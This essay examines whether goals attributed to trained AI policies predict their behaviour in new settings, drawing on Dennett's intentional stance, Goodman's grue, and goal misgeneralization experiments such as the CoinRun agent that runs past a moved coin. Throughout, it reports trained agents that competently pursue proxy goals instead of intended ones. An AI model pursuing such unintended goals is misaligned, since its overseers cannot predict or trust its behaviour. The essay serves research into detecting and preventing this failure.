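# Do goals attributed to trained AI policies predict behaviour outside the training distribution?

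## The intentional stance and policies shaped by training

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) named the method in *Intentional Systems* and pointed out that people constantly use it on each other and on animals. Researchers now use it on AI systems whose behaviour is learned in training rather than programmed by hand. For example, they might watch a system in some mazes, conclude that it is trying to reach the cheese, and expect it to do the same in mazes where they have never seen it. A claim that a system pursues a given goal is a goal attribution when someone uses it to predict what the system will do. Such claims matter because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting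 Agents from Behaviour*, want to use predictions from attributed goals and beliefs where comprehensive safety testing is not possible.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett illustrates the physical stance with an onlooker who wants to predict a chess computer's next move. The onlooker could take the actual state of the circuits, apply the laws of nature, and trace the effects of the last input through the machine until it prints a reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it pointless because the machine has far too many relevant variables. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they reliably predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

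Someone who knows the program can predict what the computer will do by working through the instructions by hand, ignoring the circuits. This is the design stance. It assumes that every part does its job, whether the parts are transistors or whole routines that generate strategies, and its predictions hold as long as nothing breaks. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock, expecting it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

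Someone playing against a chess program can seldom predict its moves from its physical state or its design. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules and aims of chess and expecting the program to make it. Like the design stance, this assumes that the program works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. Because of this added assumption, the prediction can fail without any malfunction, for example when the program is bad at endgames. People can switch between stances, and the opponent, the engineer who redesigns the program and the repairman can each take a different one towards the same machine without contradicting each other.

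### How the stance yields a prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a procedure in which an observer treats an object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For example, a player might leave a knight where a chess computer could take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook a few moves later. The observer credits the computer with the goal of winning, a lesser goal of keeping its pieces, and information about that line of play, and so predicts that it will leave the knight alone. Often this reasoning does not single out one move, but it still helps by narrowing the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have anything in their favour.

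Predictions from the intentional stance depend on the goals and information that the observer attributes to the system. For people and animals, the observer can start with default goals such as survival, food and comfort. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. A dog's desires are roughly known, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post that explained Dennett's account to readers in AI safety, raises the same difficulty for AI systems in general, since nobody can assume that they want food or comfort.

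An observer can also easily fit an attribution to behaviour they already know. Dennett credits the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the attribution adds nothing. *True Believers* ties the truth of an attribution to its predictive success, and the lectern example shows why the predictions must be ones the observer could not have made anyway. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task, defends its talk of goals by arguing that one can infer what an agent is trying to achieve from the first half of a run, and then forecast the second half far better than without that hypothesis. The paper makes no claim about mental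 states. This is a real forecast but a modest one, since the second half of a run usually resembles the first.

Dennett appeals to natural selection to explain why we can expect living things to be designed well enough for the intentional stance to work. He imagines travellers finding unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, and argues that if natural selection has been at work there, the creatures will respond appropriately to at least some of the more common kinds of event in their surroundings. The argument covers events that were common where selection took place. Trained AI systems have also undergone selection, over a range of situations that their developers chose.

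### Policies, reward and the training distribution

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, writes it as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. The rule is now usually a neural network. For example, a network that plays a video game takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible button press. A language model is also a policy, since it takes in the text so far and outputs the next piece of text. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses "policy" in this sense for networks that developers first train on large datasets and then adjust by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

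Reinforcement learning shapes a policy by reward. The learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a numerical reward, but is never shown the correct action. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes the method as a weaker form of supervised learning because the reward indicates only whether the learner is performing the task correctly. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, it searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is the standard objective stated in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

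*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also says that the reward signal defines the goal of the agent. That is a harmless way to describe what the designers want, but it can be wrong as a prediction of what the trained policy will do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that optimising a policy for a reward does not guarantee that the policy will pursue that reward rather than something that correlated with it during training. Once training stops, the reward no longer changes the network, which keeps the mapping from observations to actions that training produced.

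Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the role of the situations explicit. They call each situation a level, θ. In their running example a level is one maze, with its walls and its piece of cheese. Training draws levels from a probability distribution Λ and scores the policy by its average return:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}\Lambda(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

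Here Λ(θ) is the probability that training draws level θ, the r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation 𝔼 is the average over runs of the policy π in that level. The training distribution Λ describes which situations the policy met in training and how often. The score is an average weighted by these frequencies, so a level that turns up once in a hundred episodes carries a hundredth of the weight. A situation is off-distribution if it is of a kind that the training distribution did not contain.

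Dennett remarks that anyone can tell which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing anything about the mouse's training. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy that steers an on-screen mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. This mouse doesn't get hungry, so its training is the main reason to expect it to go anywhere in particular.

### What the observer has watched

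An observer attributes a goal to a policy from behaviour they have seen. The situations in which they saw it make up the fitting range, which need not match the training distribution. Suppose that the cheese is in the top right corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes and somewhere else in the remaining one. An observer who watches twenty training episodes has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing the cheese only in the corner. "It goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" then fit the observed behaviour equally well, although the policy was also trained on mazes where the two goals lead to different places.

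The range of situations used to fit a goal to a policy can also extend beyond the training distribution. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy that during training had only found cheese within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They observed it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner. Another such maze would be outside the policy's training distribution, but the researchers would already have seen how the policy behaved in similar mazes. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on 25-step episodes of a simple grid game and then observed it for 200 steps.

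If a forecast fails inside the training distribution, the observer may simply have watched too few episodes, and more of the same kind would have helped. But if it fails off-distribution and no training episode distinguishes between the candidate goals, watching the policy for longer in training would not have shown that the forecast was wrong.

### Proxy goals and distinguishing settings

A proxy goal requires the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not everywhere. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" as long as the cheese stays in the corner. A distinguishing setting for two candidate goals is a situation where they require different behaviour, such as a maze with the cheese at the bottom left.

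Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal version. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set margin, C. The definition checks how proxy-optimal policies do on the true goal, and not the reverse, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training on a level gives any signal against the proxy. An observer can learn from a level that gives no such signal. In a maze with no cheese, every path earns nothing, so training there would never correct a policy that walks to the corner, but somebody who sees it walk straight there has still learned something about it.

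A policy can keep pursuing a proxy even when training includes levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and one level in a hundred is distinguishing, always pursuing the proxy lowers a policy's average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return can therefore leave such a policy in place. Whether it does depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. According to Shah and colleagues, it also depends on chance, for instance through a network's random initial weights.

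### Goal misgeneralization and loss of competence

A policy that fails in a new setting may or may not be pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which moves through a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent still avoided the obstacles and followed the bot closely, and was penalised repeatedly.

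Getting stuck is a loss of competence, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization. Following the anti-expert is goal misgeneralization, in which the policy stays competent off-distribution but pursues something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and that its behaviour there fit some other goal and not the intended one. They test for the capability by asking whether a little further tuning would bring it out. They took the idea of fit from the intentional stance. It does not require the network to represent a goal, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

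When a policy loses competence, an observer who uses the intentional stance has to give it up, at least for the moment, and look at how the system works. When the policy is paired with the anti-expert, the stance still predicts its behaviour well, provided that the observer replaces the goal "visit the spheres in the right order" with "follow the partner".

The observer could also keep the goal and change the beliefs. Dennett notes that when a prediction about a person fails, we revise what we suppose the person knows, or how they weigh their goals, before we doubt their rationality. So perhaps the agent still aims at the right order but wrongly believes that its partner knows that order. This explanation is strained here, because the agent receives its past reward as an observation and would have to disregard the penalties. A change of beliefs is a more natural explanation in other cases,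 such as when an agent runs past a coin. The agent may have no interest in coins, or it may fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place.

### When a perfect fit fails

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour if its beliefs are unknown. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how each treatment affects patients in its training setting and chooses the one with the best average result. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. An observer who knows the goal and has all the old data still cannot predict which treatment the system will choose, because it could believe either of two causal models of the disease that agree on all those data but recommend opposite treatments for the new patients.

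The harder case for goal attributions is when the goal itself seems to be wrong. An observer may attribute a goal that predicts a policy's behaviour almost perfectly over the range of settings used to fit it. In a new setting where a rival goal predicts different behaviour, the policy remains as competent as before but acts as the rival predicts. For example, an agent learned to reach the coin at the right-hand end of each level of the video game CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

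The claim that this agent was after the coin can be faulted in three ways. First, the evidence may have been too thin, because nothing in the fitting range favoured the coin over the end of the level, and the observer picked one of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Second, the claim may have been false all along, because saying that a system is after a coin includes saying what it would do if the coin were somewhere else. Third, the claim may have been true of the old levels and stopped being true when the levels changed.

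Each answer has different implications for what an observer can expect before seeing the policy in a new setting. If the evidence was too thin, the intentional stance alone justifies no prediction beyond what the observer has seen. If the attribution was false all along, goal attributions do cover untried situations, and a single such situation can refute them. If the attribution was true only of the old levels, a policy has its goal relative to a setting, and a new setting requires a new attribution.

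## The CoinRun agent and other policies whose apparent goal failed outside training

AI safety researchers had discussed goal misgeneralization since at least 2016, before it had that name. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published what they claim are the first empirical demonstrations of it at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained agents on four tasks, then changed something about each task and observed what the agents did. They adapted the tasks from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates thousands of different levels, so that an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorising a few routes.

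### The coin moves

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent's only input was the pixels on the screen. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably.

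Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, without further training. The agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Repeating the training from other random starting points produced the same behaviour. "It seeks the coin" and "it heads for the right-hand end" had fitted the training episodes equally well, and moving the coin was the first test for which they predicted different behaviour.

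Lee Sharkey, one of the team, devised the test to demonstrate this kind of failure, so the failure was not a surprise. But the team could not have predicted from their general account of such failures that this agent would favour the end of the level. They give two conditions, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. In an earlier write-up of the experiments on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) suggest that the agent learned to run right because that is such a simple rule for action. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after they had seen how the agent behaved.

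An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects is hard to interpret on its own. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude script that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers think it plausible that the gap comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

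Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same trained agent with the coin visible and with the coin invisible. It earned almost the same reward either way, so seeing the coin made hardly any difference to where it went. Their agent learned by a different training algorithm and had a memory, which the agents of Langosco and colleagues lacked, so the result doesn't depend on one set-up. The coin may still have influenced the original agents slightly, because they missed it somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have.

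### A few moved coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the result, and moving it in more levels helped further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, estimated from its chart that 2 per cent had cut the failures to about a third, and also noticed that agents trained with the coin moved in more levels died or got stuck more often.

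Moving the coin in two per cent of training levels gave the agent only a weak incentive to pursue it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about six levels out of ten, as the one trained by Armstrong and colleagues did, it loses the reward in fewer than one training level in a hundred. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that always pursues the proxy can persist under such a weak signal, but here training mostly taught the agent to pursue the coin.

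Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement without scattering coins over the whole level. They placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, keeping the game and reward the same, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. A goal attributed to this agent from a narrow range of coin positions therefore predicted its behaviour across a much wider range. An observer told only that each agent had learned to collect coins would have made the same prediction for this agent and the original one, and would have been right only about this one.

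### The wall or the right

Even with the coin ruled out as the goal, "it heads for the end of the level" could describe more than one goal. The agent might be trying to reach the tall wall at the end, or it might be trying to go as far right as it can. In ordinary levels, both goals produce the same behaviour, with or without the coin.

The first evidence came from the agent's network, which has two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses that estimate to improve the actor, but the actor doesn't use it to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They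 also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as strongly as the coin. They treat these maps with caution because buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate too.

If the actor pursued whatever the critic rated highly, the agent should have tried to be at the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. This agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In the typical run they plot, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall from the left, then fell as the agent ran on.

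This ruled out "goes to the wall" as a goal for the policy, and left "moves right". It also showed that inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have given the wrong forecast every time. "Moves right" is much better supported than "seeks the coin" was, because the test with the permeable wall could have refuted it and didn't. But a policy that pressed "right" whenever the way was clear, and jumped when it wasn't, would pass the same tests, and it is debatable how much the word "goal" adds to that description. Langosco and colleagues address this with a calculation that compares goal-directed and undirected explanations of behaviour, but only in a small gridworld, not in CoinRun.

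*Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, had already looked inside a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, where it seemed to value the coin. jbkjr and Langosco ran that study's published agent on levels with the coin moved, and it went past the coin just as their own agent did. When they applied the study's tools to the new levels, the coin generally no longer added to the critic's estimate. Hilton replied that there was "no doubt" that the end of the level was the better description of the agent's aim. He added that his agent had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the new levels differed more from its training levels than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. In this case, looking inside the agent on its training levels had supported the same mistaken attribution as watching it play.

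### Two mazes

The first maze experiment follows an idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wanted to find out which proxies agents learn. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the researchers moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, which had worked just as well as going to the cheese during training. In his proposal, Hubinger noted that these two goals could lead to different behaviour in a new maze, but he did not predict which one an agent would follow.

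Reaching the corner is a more convincing goal for the mouse than moving right is for the CoinRun agent. Every maze has different walls, so the mouse has to find a new path each time, and that path often leads away from the corner for a while. If the mouse only pressed "up" and "right" out of habit, it would soon get stuck behind a wall.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Much less variety was enough to redirect the CoinRun agents. The maze agents may have kept using location because a slightly different proxy still fits their training mazes. Going to the corner,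 and then to any cheese nearby, earns full or nearly full reward as long as the cheese stays in that region. Someone watching such an agent in training could rule out the corner alone as its goal, but could not tell whether it had this mixed goal or was seeking cheese wherever it is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to deal with such proxies by changing how training levels are chosen. An adversary searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, meaning that its return is far below the best any policy could get there, and the policy trains on those. A mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps producing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization, while regret-based methods resisted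 it better but did not always prevent it. The adversary finds levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal without anyone having to think of the proxy first. The method needs a reward signal that is reliable in those levels and a simulator that can produce them.

In the second maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place each time, so a preference for one position could not explain its behaviour. Both "goes to yellow things" and "goes to diagonal lines" fitted what it did in every training maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, which may account for some of the misses.

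The 2021 version of this experiment used different objects. The agent was trained to reach a yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and almost always went to the star. jbkjr and Langosco concluded that inductive bias determines the choice when training leaves it open, but they had no theory that would have predicted colour over shape. Somebody who had seen the first version could have guessed the outcome of the second by analogy from one trained agent to another. Later researchers trained many more agents to see how stable the preference for colour is.

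The yellow-gem agent misgeneralized if its designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and nothing in the training shows which they wanted. The description "it goes to yellow things" predicts the agent's behaviour equally well either way, so an observer can identify a policy's goal correctly without knowing whether the policy has misgeneralized.

### Keys, chests and a goal fitted afterwards

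The fourth task is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent collects a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking into it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless to it and collecting them delayed the reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In training, this goal worked almost as well as the goal of opening chests, because keys were scarce and a chest was never far away. Collecting keys also comes before opening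 chests, which may have made it easier to learn.

This outcome comes closest to a successful prediction. Matthew Barnett proposed the task in 2019 because he hoped that an agent trained where chests were plentiful would learn to collect keys for their own sake, and would keep doing so when chests were scarce. He was mostly right, though he had also imagined an agent that spent all its time on keys and earned nothing, which is more extreme than what Langosco and colleagues saw.

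adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 post, suggested a different goal for the same agent: collect all the keys and then open all the chests. This fits the training levels too, since an agent that gathered the few keys and then went round the chests would earn most of the available reward. It also fits the striking part of the test, where the agent put off the last chest until it had every key. The two descriptions come apart once the keys are gone. An agent with the second goal should then go straight to the remaining chests, while "sometimes visiting chests" gives no definite forecast. adamShimi asked whether the agent did go on to the chests when it wasn't stuck on its inventory. The 2022 paper keeps the original description and does not report that check, although it does treat the episodes spent chasing the inventory as exceptions.

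More explanations of this kind are easy to invent. Perhaps the agent wants to open chests after all, but hoards keys because it believes they are scarce, as they were in training. Perhaps it goes for the inventory because it mistakes the pictures of keys there for keys in the maze. These explanations gain no support from fitting behaviour that the observer has already seen, and neither does the desire that Dennett attributes to his lectern.

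A refitted goal is useful when it lets an observer predict behaviour that they haven't yet seen and that a rival goal would not produce. "Moves right" did this at the permeable wall. One could test the keys agent by placing a single chest next to the starting point, with one key beside it and many more keys far away. An agent that hoards keys because it expects a shortage should stop once it has seen that it holds more keys than there are chests, while an agent that collects keys for their own sake should continue. An observer could still save the hoarding explanation by attributing another false belief to the agent, but each addition makes the next prediction less definite.

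Shah and colleagues also require that, in each of their examples, the policy achieve a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task in the new setting. This limits how freely one can refit the attributed goal to the behaviour. "Collect as many keys as possible" could meet this condition, because one can count the keys. Adding the clause about sometimes visiting chests makes the description more accurate but harder to score.

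### The misleading partner

The agent that follows its partner round the coloured spheres came from another group, which developed it to study how agents learn from each other's demonstrations, not to produce a failure. Ed Hughes, one of its developers, alerted Shah and colleagues to its behaviour, and they count it as a case found "in the wild".

Two goals had both seemed to fit the agent's training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner, and pairing the agent with the anti-expert distinguished between them. Over 100 randomly generated worlds, the agent scored far worse with the anti-expert than an agent that acted at random. Moving at random rarely does much harm in this game, but an agent that competently follows a bad guide gets one penalty after another.

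"Follow the partner" explains this result but doesn't quite fit the agent's behaviour in training. The partner sometimes dropped out partway through a training episode, and the agent carried on in the order it had been shown. An agent whose only goal was to stay close to its partner would have had nothing to do at that point. Shah and colleagues list the agent's goal as imitating what it has seen demonstrated, which fits better. Goals attributed to trained policies often need this kind of correction, because the simplest goal that explains a failure may not explain the policy's earlier success in training.

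People who knew how the agent was built had some reason to expect the failure. Its training included a side task, separate from the reward, of predicting where the partner was, so the network was partly trained to attend to the partner. The developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to copy, but suggesting a repair does not show that anyone had forecast the behaviour before seeing it.

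### Asking for the value of 6

A language model can show the same pattern without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer that evaluates simple sums, such as j + o − 6, and asks the user for the value of any unknown letter. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. These examples stand in for the training data.

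The ten examples fit several goals: asking for whatever the model needs to know, asking exactly two questions before answering, or asking at least one. Shah and colleagues tested the model on sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one unknown it usually asked one question, and with three it asked three, which ruled out the two-question goal. With no unknowns it still asked a question, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Given 6 + 2, for instance, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user replied with 6, it correctly answered 8. Shah and colleagues conclude that its goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering.

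The redundant question can also be explained without a goal. In all ten examples the first reply to a request is a question, so a system that continued the pattern would ask one too. But a system that copied the pattern exactly would have asked two questions when there was one unknown, and the model asked only one. So the model had learned more than the layout of the examples but had not fully learned their point. Shah and colleagues do not report predicting this result. The test was easy to think of once somebody noticed that every example had two unknowns, but it is harder to notice everything that a long prompt keeps constant.

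### Goals between two candidates

Unlike most of the tests so far, the grid game with 25-step training episodes, which Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, gave a mixed result. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy therefore collects shields while monsters remain and then collects apples.

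Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step episodes could do well by preferring shields at all times or only when in danger. Shah and colleagues ran such an agent for 200 steps, by which time it had often destroyed all the monsters. It still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. But it didn't prefer shields completely, so its behaviour lay somewhere between the two candidate goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the game without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

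Neither candidate goal would have predicted this well. An observer could say that the agent wants both shields and apples, and choose weights to match the numbers collected. But a goal with adjustable weights can fit many results, so the observer would have to set the weights using some episodes and test them on others. The training episodes contained some relevant evidence, since the agent earned points for eating apples but none for picking up shields, but this was not enough to separate the two goals in practice.

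In a second game, the agent's own progress changed its situation, without anyone altering the environment. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and it learned continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and its behaviour fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Then it became good enough to fell nearly every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. An observer who attributed a goal to the agent while it was clumsy would have needed to ask what it would do once it was skilled.

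### How often attributed goals fail

These experiments show that the goals people attribute to trained policies can fail in new settings, and what those failures look like. They don't show how often this happens, because the examples were selected for failure. Langosco and colleagues chose tasks to produce failures, and Shah and colleagues write that they designed many of their examples to do so.

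Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account identifies cases where training could yield either of two goals but "does not predict in advance" which one it will yield. Knowing both candidates still helps an observer choose which situation to test. They also suggest estimating how often goal misgeneralization occurs by taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many of the changes lead to it.

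## The view that the stance alone licenses no prediction beyond what was observed

Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued in a comment on the 2021 post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that the stance's success in observed situations is no reason to expect it to work in others. On this view, someone who had watched the CoinRun agent in training, with the coin at the end of the level, had no good reason to predict that the agent would follow the coin if it were moved.

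### Shah's argument

The post follows Dennett in holding that a system is an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Shah accepts this as an account of what people mean by "agent", but he thinks arguments about the dangers of AI need more. People who make those arguments predict that a system, once deployed, will do something new that leads to human extinction, and they typically explain this by saying it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if pursuing a goal only means being predictable from the intentional stance, this doesn't explain why the stance should keep working in new circumstances. It has worked in the circumstances people have observed, none of which involved human extinction.

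Shah does not number his steps, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. To say that a system pursues a goal is to say that an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing that goal to it.
2. The observer's evidence for this is that such predictions have succeeded within the fitting range.
3. Success in one range of situations is a reason to expect success in a different range only if there is some reason to think that whatever made the predictions succeed will carry over.
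4. The intentional stance supplies no such reason, because an observer can use it without knowing what produces the behaviour.
5. Therefore, the stance alone gives no reason to expect successful predictions in situations unlike those in the fitting range.

Shah concludes that forecasts about novel circumstances must draw on something other than the stance, such as knowledge of how a system works, extrapolations from empirical trends, or analyses of inductive bias. The post's author, jbkjr, agrees that such forecasts need further assumptions, but still treats the stance as the account of what an agent is.

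The argument depends mainly on premise 3, since premise 1 is Dennett's own position and premise 2 only describes the observer's evidence. Shah's comment links to an earlier discussion with an example that supports premise 4. Two programs play noughts and crosses, one by searching ahead for the best move and the other by looking up each position in a giant table. They make exactly the same moves, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching their games, and predicts both equally well by crediting them with the goal of winning. If the rules are then reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the other keeps making the moves in its table and loses to any halfway competent opponent.

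One could object that Dennett gives natural selection as a reason to expect the stance to keep working. But that reason is a claim about a system's history, which an observer has to know or assume in addition to the goal. A defender of Shah's argument can count it as one of the further premises the argument requires.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why a long run of successes cannot be the whole reason to expect more. His point supports premise 3, which may still seem too strict because people ordinarily take such a run as some reason to expect more, without asking what produced the successes.

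### Goodman's "grue"

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove that reasoning from past cases to new ones is reliable. Goodman thought it was a mistake to look for such a proof. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked instead why past cases support some generalisations and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates this with two inferences of the same form. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that supports the claim that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons.

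In Goodman's main example, every emerald examined before some future time *t* is green. He calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. These emeralds are therefore all grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But the grue hypothesis implies that the next emerald dug up after *t* will be blue rather than green. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true, because the hypothesis only requires that the emeralds nobody has examined by then are blue. One could define endless variants with other colours or dates.

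Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" cannot show that "grue" is artificial or that "green" is the right word to use in predictions. Goodman shows this by adding a second word, "bleen", for blue things that someone examines before *t* and green things that nobody examines before *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find our words artificial, because they would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen".

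Goodman's own solution is that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words that pick out the same things, in many more past predictions. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he prefers the one with the better entrenched words. This describes what people do but doesn't explain why it should work. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls Goodman's conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since our habits of classification might be a historical accident. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (published online in 2022) argues that the solution is inadequate. Scorzato (2025) proposes another in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, which treats "all emeralds are green" as a miniature scientific model, and the riddle as a question about how scientists choose between models.

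### A goal that fits just as well

One can build a goal for the CoinRun agent in the same way. Call it the switching goal: the agent seeks the coin in levels like those seen so far, and otherwise goes right. "Like those seen so far" means here that the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. Let *L* be the set of all such levels, and let *b*(θ) be the behaviour that a goal calls for in level θ. Then

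$$b_{\text{switch}}(\theta)=\begin{cases}b_{\text{coin}}(\theta) & \text{if } \theta\in L\\ b_{\text{right}}(\theta) & \text{if } \theta\notin L\end{cases}$$

Every level in the observer's record belongs to *L*, so the switching goal and the plain goal "seeks the coin" call for the same behaviour in all of them. If the agent sometimes slips, both goals can allow for the same slips. The record *D* is then exactly as probable under one goal as under the other, and by Bayes' rule their relative probability stays where it was before the observer saw anything:

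$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{switch}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{switch})}$$

More training levels would not change this ratio. If the observer thinks coin-seeking is the more likely goal, it must be because of what they believed beforehand.

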